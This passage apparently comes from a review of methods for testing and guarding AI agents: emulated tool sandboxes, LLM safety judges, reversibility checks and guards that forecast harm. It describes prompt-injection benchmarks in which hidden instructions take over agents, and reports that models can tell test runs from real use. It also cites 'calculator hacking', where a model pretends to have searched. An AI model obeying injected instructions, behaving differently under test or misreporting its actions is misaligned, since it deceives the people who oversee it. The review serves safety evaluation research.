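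This test has no real lock, so the emulator's reply can't be checked against a correct one. In EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues could check a prediction by running the tool's code, but ToolEmu's emulator only has to be plausible and consistent. People therefore have to decide whether a failure in the sandbox could happen in reality.

### What the 68.8% measures

ToolEmu's benchmark has 144 test cases and 36 toolkits containing 311 tools. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu found as valid. According to ToolEmu's evaluator, even the safest agent of 2023 failed in 23.9% of cases.

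*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, reports these figures and adds that emulation has a "31.2% false positive rate". That label is wrong. The 31.2% is the share of flagged failures that people didn't confirm, which is 100% minus ToolEmu's precision of 68.8%.

The 68.8% figure doesn't determine what share of safe trajectories ToolEmu flags by mistake (the false positive rate) or what share of real failures it finds (recall). Suppose an evaluator flags 100 of 400 trajectories, and people confirm 69 of the flags. The table shows two possibilities for the other 300.

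| | 20 failures missed | 100 failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 13% |
| Recall | 78% | 41% |
| True failure rate | 22% | 42% |

The same gap affects the 23.9%. The true failure rate on a set of test cases is

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall.

If the 68.8% precision applied to the safest agent, its true failure rate would be 16% if ToolEmu found every failure and 33% if it found only half. Precision usually falls as real failures become rarer, so it may have been below 68.8% for the safest agent.

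Recall is unlikely to be perfect, because language models miss some unsafe behaviour even when the tools are real. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a benchmark with working tools, found that GPT-4.1 and other models acting as evaluators often missed cases where an agent carried out an unsafe request through tool calls without agreeing to it in words. These evaluators also wrongly took tool errors and failed logins as signs that the agent had failed at its task.

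### How closely invented replies match real ones

*MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, June 2026) compared simulated replies with real ones from Lark, a workplace app for messages, calendars and documents. The comparison used 50 recorded calls to Lark's 14 tools, of which 25 calls had succeeded and 25 had failed. The researchers reconstructed the data as it stood before each call, so that a simulator wouldn't go wrong merely because a user or calendar was missing.

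One simulator worked from the tools' documentation alone. For the other, people made valid calls to the live service from test accounts, and a language model altered these calls to provoke errors, for example by leaving out a required field. A language model then used the recorded replies to write a Python program that imitates each tool.

| | Documentation only | Built from real calls |
|---|---|---|
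| Successful calls that also succeeded in simulation | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Failed calls that also failed in simulation | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 58% | 94% |

A simulator that accepted every call would have agreed with Lark 50% of the time, and the 58% agreement, measured on only 50 calls, has a margin of error of about 14 points. The documentation-only simulator may therefore have been no better than guessing. Like ToolEmu's emulator, it worked from a description, but this result comes from one app and a different system.

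The two kinds of mismatch have opposite effects on a safety test. The documentation-only simulator rejected 13 calls that really worked, partly because it invented restrictions, as the models in EnvSimBench did with the wildlife observations. When an emulator wrongly rejects a harmful call, the harm doesn't appear in the test and the agent looks safer than it is. The simulator also accepted eight calls that Lark had refused. Such an emulator can report harm that the real tool would have prevented.

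*Breaking Agents* (2024) raises the same concern, that a real tool may have safeguards the emulator doesn't reproduce. A dangerous reply in the sandbox therefore isn't necessarily a real threat. In the invented case, the lock's real app might refuse to grant access without an end date, or ask the owner to confirm it by phone.

The program built from real calls is much more faithful, but it needs access to the live service, which emulation is supposed to make unnecessary. Emulation is also faster, taking about 15 minutes compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox, according to Li, Fung and colleagues.

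A simulated tool reply can differ from the real one without changing the judgement of whether a task succeeded. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multi-step tasks for which a benchmark's official program could check whether GPT-4o had succeeded. A language model judged the same solutions twice, once with replies from real tools and once with simulated replies. With real tools, it correctly identified 96.7% of the successes and 87.5% of the failures. With simulated tools, it identified 91.3% of the successes and again 87.5% of the failures.

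Gecko combines a language model with fixed rules, and it checks whether the agent completed its task, which is often easier than judging harm. In the lock example, a reply that changes "until Friday" to "until further notice" might not affect whether the cleaner gets in, but it determines whether the agent has done something dangerous. Gecko caught every call with a formatting error, such as text where the tool needs a number. When a call had the right format but the wrong meaning, such as a company's name in place of its stock symbol, Gecko caught only 63–71% of the errors, depending on the language model it used.

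Errors may be concentrated in certain tools. *SynthTools* (2025) tested each of its simulated tools with 8–10 difficult calls and had an automatic checker assess the replies. The checker found no errors in 57% of the tools and two or more errors in 10%. The simulator did best on calls with formal errors, at 95.9%, and worst on calls that should have worked, at 82.5%. A sandbox's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether to trust a verdict that depends on one tool.

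### Do realistic tests find more harm?

Li, Fung and colleagues argue in their May 2026 survey that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. Their main example compares ToolEmu's 23.9% with results from *OpenAgentSafety*, which gave agents a real command line, browser and messaging tools inside an isolated system. Those agents behaved unsafely in 50–86% of "safety-vulnerable" tasks, even when the user's request was harmless. If realism causes this difference, emulated tests understate how often agents behave unsafely.

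But the two benchmarks differ in almost every other way. The 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu, while 50–86% is the range across agents in *OpenAgentSafety*, so the fairest comparison is with 50%. The agents come from different years, and later ones can carry out longer and more damaging sequences of actions. The tasks and the rules for what counts as unsafe also differ. ToolEmu's rate covers all of its test cases, whereas *OpenAgentSafety*'s covers only tasks in which something unsafe could happen. ToolEmu is also the only one of the survey's 40 benchmarks in which a language model plays the tools, so any peculiarity of ToolEmu could be mistaken for an effect of emulation.

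The survey's explanation is that agents in less realistic tests can seem safe because they aren't capable enough to do harm. This isn't a clear reason to prefer real tools, because agents can cause harm more easily with an emulator that accepts sloppy calls than with a real program that may reject them.

Li, Fung and colleagues also compared the same twelve models on four benchmarks, so differences between the benchmarks' results could not come from testing different models. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test whether instructions hidden in an email or web page can take control of an agent. The survey classes AgentDojo's environment as more realistic, and all twelve models failed more often on AgentDojo than on InjecAgent. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 100% of AgentDojo cases and 0% of InjecAgent cases.

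These figures fit the survey's claim, but they are odd. The survey suggests that highly capable agents follow every instruction they meet, including hidden ones, but that doesn't explain why the same models ignored all the hidden instructions in InjecAgent. The difference could come from the benchmarks' different attacks and scoring rules, or from a scoring error. The survey points out that the models rank similarly across most parts of AgentDojo, but a consistent scoring error would also produce that pattern. Neither benchmark uses a language model to play the tools, so the comparison isn't direct evidence about ToolEmu.

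Realism could also matter because an agent may notice that it is in a test and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to tell its own test runs from its conversations with real users. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from every type of conventional test as tests, along with 5.4% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. An agent might also recognise a test from an emulated bank with one suspicious account, though this experiment didn't include ToolEmu.

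### The same agent with simulated and real tools

To isolate the effect of emulation, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks with emulated and real tools, and compare how often it does harm. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) calls for such evidence before anyone applies a sandbox's results to deployment, including comparisons of safety incidents and of how agents rank in the two settings. As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have made this comparison for tests like ToolEmu's.

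A small experiment in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced one simulated distance calculator with a live service that returns real driving distances. The models failed in similar ways with both tools when they received errors, empty replies or misleading values. But the researchers retrained the models for the live service, so they didn't compare the same agent in both settings. The experiment also tested only distance lookups, which can't do much harm.

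Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, come closest. They used about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. In each case, a model took over at a late point in the recording and continued the work, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had much more to go on than a specification:

- It could look up what the tools had returned in the original recording.
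- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on it that needed no network.
- It could search a database of tool calls and replies from other conversations.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a second instance of GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A detector that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated one about 50% of the time. The researchers had adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to make it harder to detect, and the detector was the same model as the simulator, so a different detector might do better.

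When GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded work with simulated tools, it committed each type of misbehaviour about as often as it had with the real tools. This is the best available evidence that simulated tools can give roughly correct rates. However, it comes from a well-recorded coding environment where real code supplied many of the replies, so it doesn't carry over to a language model that has to make up a bank's replies from a page of documentation. The 11.6% suggests how unrealistic the replies were without such help.

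### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

A failure in an emulated sandbox, once people have confirmed that it is realistic, establishes that the agent can cause a certain kind of harm. The developer can then fix the agent or add a confirmation step without knowing how often the failure would occur. Estimating the rate also requires knowledge of how often the circumstances arise. If p(c) is the probability of circumstance c in real use and f(c) is the agent's chance of failing in it,

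real failure rate = Σ p(c) · f(c).

A test draws its circumstances with different probabilities, q(c), and measures

test failure rate = Σ q(c) · f(c).

Suppose an agent handles requests to give a contact access to a lock, and two contacts share the requested name in one of every 1,000 requests. The agent picks the wrong person in 40% of these cases and makes a serious mistake in 0.1% of the others, so its real failure rate is about 0.14%. If an adversarial emulator invents a second contact with the same name in half of the tests, the measured failure rate is about 20%, even if every reply is realistic and the evaluator makes no mistakes.

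An adversarial test can also underestimate the failure rate if its author overlooks the circumstances that cause most real failures. *SafeSearch* (2025), which tests search agents on simulated unreliable websites, says its failure rate shows how susceptible an agent is and doesn't estimate how common failures are in deployment.

If testers knew the probability of each circumstance c in real use, p(c), and in the sandbox, q(c), they could weight each result by p(c)/q(c) and recover the real rate. Williams and colleagues suggest a correction of this kind for future work, in which testers would deliberately oversample risky conversations. When an emulator makes up the circumstances, testers know neither probability.

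Researchers can also take the circumstances from real use. In their main experiment, Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with one version of ChatGPT and had its successor write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and used the results to forecast the rates after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

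The largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly. An environment that looks realistic in most respects can therefore still give a badly wrong rate for a failure that depends on a tool.

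Overall, simulation was no more accurate than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous version. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it was more useful for noticing a change than for predicting the level of a stable rate.

Even a perfect simulation can't measure very rare failures with a small sample. If an agent passed all 144 of ToolEmu's test cases, its failure rate on similar cases could still be as high as 2%, at the 95% confidence level. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

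*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests agents with simulated tools, proposes moving gradually towards real conditions. Testers would first add unreliable tools and ambiguous situations to the simulator, then move selected cases to test versions of real applications. Finally, they would let the agent do a limited amount of real work under supervision, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

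## Judging whether a proposed action is risky

In the sandbox tests, a language model graded the agent's behaviour after the agent had finished. A guard meant to prevent harm has to judge an action before the agent takes it. If an agent deletes the Thursday meeting, for example, the record may then contain six cancellation notices that a judge can read, but a guard would have to predict those notices from the proposed deletion.

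### Judging finished records

Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) built an early test of hindsight, *R-Judge*, from 569 records of agents at work, 81 of them taken from ToolEmu. Each record contains the user's instruction, the agent's thoughts and actions, and the environment's replies. Annotators labelled each one safe or unsafe. In one unsafe record, a user who is leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too. Most of the records involve instructions that an attacker has hidden in something the agent reads.

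The main score was F1, which combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

GPT-4o had the highest F1 score of the 11 models, 74.5%, followed by Llama 3 8B with 61.0%. Random labels would score 51.3%, but a program that called every record unsafe would score 69.0%, since 52.7% of the records are unsafe. GPT-4o was the only model to score higher than that program. On the records with hidden instructions, it identified 91.5% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 58% of the safe ones.

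### Judging before the click

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested foresight. Annotators explored 193 real websites and recorded 4,939 actions, giving each one of three labels:

- SAFE actions have only trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
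- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, or may affect other people. Examples are sending an email and booking a test drive.

A HIGH label means someone should probably check before the agent goes ahead. The action may still be correct, since the user may have asked for the test drive.

The tested model saw the page, the proposed action and the label definitions. Annotators, unlike the model, could carry out an action they were unsure about and then revise its label. Some labels therefore rest on what actually happened, which makes them a better standard for foresight.

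The table gives accuracy over the three labels, followed by recall on HIGH-risk actions, both in percent. The models worked from screenshots.

| Model | Little-visited sites (143 actions) | New domains (1,669) | New sites in known domains (650) | Known sites (495) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.6 / 14.0 | 38.3 / 22.3 | 42.8 / 21.1 | 39.0 / 20.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.9 / 64.0 | 45.9 / 66.3 | 58.4 / 79.5 | 45.1 / 78.2 |
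| GPT-4o | 48.3 / 24.0 | 60.6 / 39.0 | 50.2 / 47.5 | 59.4 / 42.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.0 / 40.0 | 55.9 / 38.1 | 54.2 / 51.2 | 54.7 / 46.2 |
| o3 | 55.0 / 31.2 | 62.0 / 38.7 | 54.9 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 84.6 / 86.0 | 75.2 / 66.8 | 87.8 / 90.2 | 86.7 / 83.2 |

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 missed about half or more of the HIGH-risk actions in every group. GPT-4o-mini identified more of them, but it recognised at most 22% of the LOW-risk actions, so it probably rated many minor actions HIGH. Extended reasoning raised Claude's accuracy in all four groups but did not raise its recall on HIGH-risk actions in any of them.

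Training on 1,982 labelled actions made a 7-billion-parameter model much better than the large commercial models. Its recall on HIGH-risk actions rose from 20% to 76% overall. "Known" and "new" in the table refer to this training set, which contained no social or entertainment sites. On those sites, the trained model still missed a third of the HIGH-risk actions. It did better on little-visited sites, but that group has only about 50 HIGH-risk actions, so the margin of error is about ten points.

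Some of the errors were failures to predict what an action would do. One model labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH, although clicking it doesn't necessarily place an order. Models also labelled intermediate steps of a passport application HIGH, even though nothing happens until the user submits the form. Zheng and colleagues suggest that guards need a better model of what each action does to the page.

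### Newer models

The models that worked from screenshots in 2025 are now well out of date. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on both finished records and proposed tool calls. GPT-5.4 labelled 91.8% of R-Judge's records correctly. A year earlier, *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured 68.1% for GPT-4o and an average of 95.7% for a single human annotator. R-Judge has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen its records in training, which could explain part of the gain.

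GPT-5.4 averaged 83.0% over three sets of finished records and 81.3% over two sets of proposed tool calls, so on average it did only slightly better when it could see the outcome. Scores within each group varied widely. Among the finished records, it scored 91.8% on R-Judge and 65.9% on ATBench. Among the proposed calls, it scored 93.9% on TS-Bench-Dojo and 68.8% on TS-Bench-Harm. Because the sets contain different actions, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the outcome. Isolating it would require judging the same actions with and without their results. The outcome may also matter less for hidden instructions, which a judge can often recognise before anything goes wrong.

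GPT-5.4's low score on TS-Bench-Harm came mostly from flagging safe actions. Its accuracy and its F1 of 76.4% imply that, out of every 100 actions, it correctly flagged about 50 and correctly passed about 18. The same calculation shows that another guard in the comparison correctly passed 46, so at least 46 of the 100 were safe. GPT-5.4 therefore flagged at least 60% of the safe actions.

### Strict and lenient standards

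A judge can also score lower because its threshold for calling an action unsafe differs from the annotators'. In the calendar case, a strict annotator might call the deletion unsafe because the agent didn't ask first, while a lenient one might accept it because the user wanted the afternoon clear.

Luo and colleagues used ASSEBench, a collection of finished records, to measure how much the choice of standard matters. They made a strict and a lenient set of labels for 1,476 of the records. Annotators first marked borderline cases as ambiguous, then judged those cases again by each standard. The table gives the accuracy of five models on each set.

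| Model | Strict labels | Lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.6% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.0% | 82.6% |

On the same records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first of the five models under the strict labels and last under the lenient ones. It rarely missed an unsafe case, which helps its score under strict labels but hurts it under lenient ones. Gemini's accuracy changed by nearly 15 points between the two sets of labels. If it gave the same answers both times, the labels must differ on at least that share of the records.

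A judge can learn the standard from examples. AgentAuditor, the method the paper is named after, finds three similar labeled records and shows them to the judge with an explanation of each label. With these examples, Gemini's accuracy rose to 91.3% on the strict labels and 91.4% on the lenient ones. On R-Judge, it rose from 81.2% to 96.1%. The examples came from the same dataset as the test records, so an operator would first have to label some of the agent's own records to get a similar benefit.

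Asking Gemini to reason step by step, without examples, raised its recall on R-Judge from 83% to 90% but lowered its accuracy from 81% to 78%. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the model focusing on unlikely risks. In *WebGuard*, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy but not its recall, so reasoning doesn't reliably make a judge more or less cautious.

### Can the action be undone?

Whether an action can be undone is a narrower question than whether it is risky. The answer doesn't depend on what the user wanted or authorised, and researchers can often check it by trying to undo the action.

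Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, answer it with hand-written rules. For each tool that changes data, a person records whether another tool reverses it exactly, reverses it at a cost, or can't reverse it. Before the agent acts, a program looks for a sequence of undo steps and scores the sequence by its weakest step:

score = min over undo steps u of φ(u).

An exact reversal can score up to 1, a reversal with a cancellation fee scores less, and a sent email scores 0. The program blocks any action that scores below 0.80 or has no complete undo sequence.

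Kang and colleagues measured task rewards, so their results don't show how well either the rules or a language model can judge reversibility. They tested six agents in three customer-service domains. The rules raised the average reward in 8 of the 18 combinations, and a language-model critic that reviewed each change raised it in 9. Nobody labelled the 1,745 actions that the rules blocked, so some of the blocks may have been mistakes. In one airline test, blocking changes indiscriminately seems to have helped as much as judging them. The researchers left the program with no usable undo rules, so it blocked nearly every change, and the agent's reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules.

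Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five classes, ranging from tools whose calls are harmless to repeat or reverse to tools whose calls nobody can undo. They drafted the labels with AI assistance. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's proposals in batches. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 put the tool in a less reversible class. This suggests that whether a call can be undone is less clear-cut than it looks, but the comparison doesn't measure accuracy or independent agreement, because an AI helped with both sets of labels.

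Some of the disagreements were about whether other people might have seen the change, or who could reverse it. Whether a change can be reversed can also depend on what has happened since. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later additions. The documented way to undo a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, failed to restore a merge that had been in progress.

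An agent can't simply rely on the tools' own descriptions either. Many tools carry hints about whether they only read data or may destroy it, but for 118 of 481 tools, these hints implied a different class from the draft one. For 20 of those 118, an agent following the hints could have proceeded without the approval that the draft class required.

No published study appears to have measured how often language models correctly judge whether an action can be undone. *WebGuard* comes closest, because its distinction between LOW and HIGH risk depends partly on whether the user can undo the action.

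### Checks with fixed rules

Catching some mistakes doesn't require a judgement about risk. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) before they run. It checks whether the command follows the shell's syntax, whether the program named in the command exists, and whether that program's help text lists the options used.

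The test set had 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones. The program caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks alone caught half of the errors. Every false alarm came from the third check, when the program had failed to extract a real option from the help text. Skipping one ambiguous kind of option reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.0% without lowering recall, but the test contained no errors involving that kind of option.

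A typical check took less than three milliseconds, and its mistakes were easy to trace. But a correctly written command can pass all three checks and still do harm, for example by deleting the wrong folder, so the 95.8% can't be compared with a language model's recall on risky actions.

Althoubi also found that the format of an action affects whether a mistake is visible. When an agent specified an edit to a program by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, the edit corrupted the file without an error message in 99.1% of cases. Edits that quoted the code to be replaced failed visibly when the match was strict, so the agent could try again.

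### When few actions are risky

Risky cases are common in these tests. More than half of R-Judge's records are unsafe, and about 22% of *WebGuard*'s actions are HIGH-risk. An agent in ordinary use probably proposes risky actions far less often.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed actions are risky, and a judge has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It flags 16 of the 20 risky actions and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Its precision is 16/114, or 14%, so the user has to review about seven warnings for every risky action caught. Its accuracy is 89.8%, lower than the 98% achieved by labeling every action safe.

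With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The same judge would have a precision of 90% on data with R-Judge's base rate. At a base rate of 2%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 1.6% for half of its warnings to be right.

*StepGuard* reports how often four guard models were right on safe and on unsafe examples. The table applies those rates to the same 1,000 actions.

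| Guard | Risky actions caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 20 | 720 | 3% | 28% |
| ShieldAgent | 19 | 565 | 3% | 43% |
| TS-Guard | 15 | 55 | 21% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | 11 | 29% | 97% |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 0 | – | 98% |

The two guards that catch nearly every risky action would interrupt the agent more than half the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct has the highest precision and accuracy of the four but misses 16 of the 20 risky actions. The false-alarm rates might be lower in ordinary use, where most safe actions are plainly harmless, than in test sets, which often include safe actions that resemble unsafe ones.

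On the TS-Bench-Dojo benchmark, Qwen3-Guard, a filter for harmful text, caught none of the risky actions but still had an accuracy of about 71%.

### Stated probabilities of harm

A probability of harm would be more useful than a risk label, because an operator could set a lower threshold for a bank transfer than for a calendar entry. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. No published study appears to have tested whether the probabilities that language models state for single actions are calibrated.

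A few studies from 2026 tested something similar:

- *NEXUS* (2026) scores an agent's planned tool calls with a small statistical model fitted to features such as the number of irreversible steps. Recalibration with Platt scaling reduced its ECE by a factor of about 6.5. All 428 cases were synthetic, and no language model stated the probabilities.
- *ProbGuard* (2026) predicts whether a partly written answer will become unsafe. To get a frequency to compare with the prediction, the researchers had a model finish each answer 16 times.
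- *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested filters for harmful text. The best had an average ECE of 0.0875, and some of the most accurate filters had less reliable confidence.
- *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had language models estimate how often other agents would succeed on cybersecurity tests. The ECE was only 1.6–4.1 percentage points, but the models saw the results of similar agents and predicted overall success rates, not the outcome of one action.

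The method in *ProbGuard* could work for agents in a test environment that researchers can reset, but nobody can repeat a real bank transfer 16 times from the same starting point. Sixteen repetitions are also too few to detect small risks. If an action has a 1% chance of causing harm, all 16 repetitions will be harmless 85% of the time.

Calibration also depends on how strictly annotators define harm. If they call 10% of a set of actions harmful under one standard and 20% under another, forecasts that average 10% can be calibrated only to the first.

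### Why small probabilities are hard to check

If each run has a probability p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without an incident is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, a tester needs enough harmless runs that this result would have a chance of at most 5% if the risk were 1%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 299.

It takes about 300 runs without an incident to show with 95% confidence that an agent causes incidents in less than 1% of runs. For a small risk p, the number is roughly 3/p, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. If one incident occurs, the 1% bound takes about 470 runs instead. The runs also have to resemble the agent's future work, since 300 harmless calendar deletions are little evidence that its bank transfers will be safe.

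Suppose a model estimates a 0.1% risk of harm for each of 300 actions, and none causes harm. This would happen 74% of the time if the estimate were right, but also 22% of the time if the true risk were 0.5%, so the test can't reliably distinguish an accurate estimate from one that is five times too low.

The usual scores also change little in response to such errors. If the true risk is 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099. A forecast of 0.1% is ten times too low, but it raises the expected score by only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081, which is less than 1%. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises the same error more heavily. Its expected value rises from 0.056 to 0.070, or about 25%, but measuring that difference still requires enough runs for some harm to occur.

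## Forecasting harm later in a task, and acting on the forecast

A judge that looks at one action at a time can approve every step that leads up to a harmful one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent has to publish a summary of an internal report. It opens the report, writes a draft on its own computer, publishes the draft, and confirms that it was published. Opening the report and writing the draft do no harm, but publishing the draft does, because it still contains personal details that the rules forbid the agent to release.

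In this case, a guard could wait and block the publication. An earlier warning would save the agent some work but wouldn't prevent any more harm. In other cases, a guard that waits for the damage to appear is too late, because the action that caused it has already run. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that gets a project to run by upgrading its computer's main copy of Python, a programming language. But other programs on the computer depend on the old version, and the user may have to reinstall the operating system to repair them.

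An agent's own failures can cause such harm without an attacker. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 523 risky trajectories in which these failures stay hidden for a while and then lead to serious consequences.

### Forecasting delayed damage

SafePred, the guard that Chen and colleagues presented in February 2026, uses a language model to predict how each proposed action will change the screen and how it will affect the rest of the task, for instance by creating an obstacle that the agent can't undo. The model predicts the long-term effect directly because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation too unreliable. It also lists the safety rules that the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action.

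Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor, on 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm and on web tasks from WASP, in which an attacker has hidden instructions. HarmonyGuard, an earlier guard, checks actions against the rules without forecasting. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Guard | OS-Harm: kept the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: kept the rules | WASP: completed |
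|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

Most of these gains have little to do with delayed harm. Chen and colleagues class all the attacks in WASP as short-term risks and only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term ones. Without a guard, the agent followed the rules in 41 of those 44 tasks. With SafePred it followed them in all 44, but when the researchers removed the long-term prediction, it followed them in only 41. The forecast of later harm therefore made a difference in about three tasks. A general instruction to be careful, without any forecasting, also produced 44 out of 44, although the agent then completed only one task.

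The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on the 44 long-term tasks as 35.0%, but that is the rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 44 equals 35.0%. With SafePred, the agent completed 35 tasks overall, 24 of them short-term, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25%. Without a guard, it completed ten of the long-term tasks.

Chen and colleagues also had several guards label each step of recorded WASP trajectories as safe or unsafe. SafePred labeled 90.6% of the steps correctly and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. The labels cover only the current step, so they don't show whether the long-term predictions came true. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks focus on immediate violations and don't represent delayed harm.

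### Warning before the first hazard

DreamGuard, which Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, presented in August, is a small neural network that reads numerical encodings of the agent's actions and observations. It keeps a running summary of the trajectory and gives each proposed action two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger building up. The second score learns to rise as a hazardous action comes closer. If that action is d steps away, the training target is

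exp(−(d − 1)/ρ),

where ρ controls how quickly the target falls with distance. Beyond a fixed number of steps, the target is zero. The score therefore reflects how near a hazard is, and a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm.

Lin, Yu and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a set of trajectories in which risk accumulates over several steps, and tested it on other trajectories from the same set. It stopped 96.3% of the unsafe trajectories before the first hazardous action, 3.6 steps ahead on average, and wrongly stopped 3.7% of the safe ones. The detection and false-alarm rates on this set are all multiples of 1/27, so the test probably included only 27 unsafe and 27 safe trajectories. If so, DreamGuard stopped 26 of the 27 unsafe ones, and the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 81% to almost 100%.

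DreamGuard gave fewer early warnings on unfamiliar data. On ASSE-Security, a set of records involving leaks, stolen credentials and similar problems, it stopped 77.2% of the unsafe trajectories but only 34.8% before the first hazard. Most harm in this set is immediate, which gives a guard less opportunity to warn early, so the lower figure doesn't only reflect a loss of skill. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard wrongly stopped 29.4% of the safe trajectories.

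A guard that stopped every agent at its first action would nearly always intervene before the harm, so a high rate of early intervention isn't in itself evidence of foresight. Lin, Yu and colleagues tested DreamGuard without the network that summarises the trajectory. On ASSE-Security, this version intervened before the first hazard in 61.7% of unsafe trajectories, far more often than the full system, but it also stopped 73.7% of the safe ones.

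On SafetyDrift, SafePred flagged 37.0% of the unsafe trajectories and 44.4% of the safe ones, no better than guessing. The comparison favours DreamGuard, which was trained on similar trajectories, but it still suggests that SafePred's results on OS-Harm and WASP don't carry over to tasks where risk builds up slowly.

In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73% and a utility rate of 90% on harmless tasks. This was the best trade-off among the guards tested, but the safety rate was well below the 96.3% on recorded trajectories from SafetyDrift.

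### Six actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues scored forecasts of what would happen at particular later steps, which neither guard's developers did. They used recordings from HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with rules about tools and data, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. They tested seven models, and their curves for each set cover five. Horizon 1 is the proposed action, so horizon 6 is the fifth action after it. The curves extend to horizon 6 for HarnessAudit and horizon 3 for IS-Bench.

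The researchers also varied how much the models knew about the rules. In one condition, the models received all the rules for the task, and in another, they received rules extracted from a separate set of examples. The household tasks also had a condition in which the models received only general safety advice.

Accuracy often stayed fairly stable as the horizon grew, but several models' recall and risk consistency dropped sharply after horizon 1. Risk consistency measures whether a forecaster identifies a rule that the action actually breaks. Zhao and colleagues plot these results as curves without a table of values, so the pattern is clearer than the size of the drop. They describe no general trend for precision.

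For Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit, recall and risk consistency were lower at every later horizon than at horizon 1, whichever rules and method the model used. But recall stayed comparatively stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, the model trained to simulate environments, when it forecast directly, and some models' scores on the household tasks recovered at later horizons.

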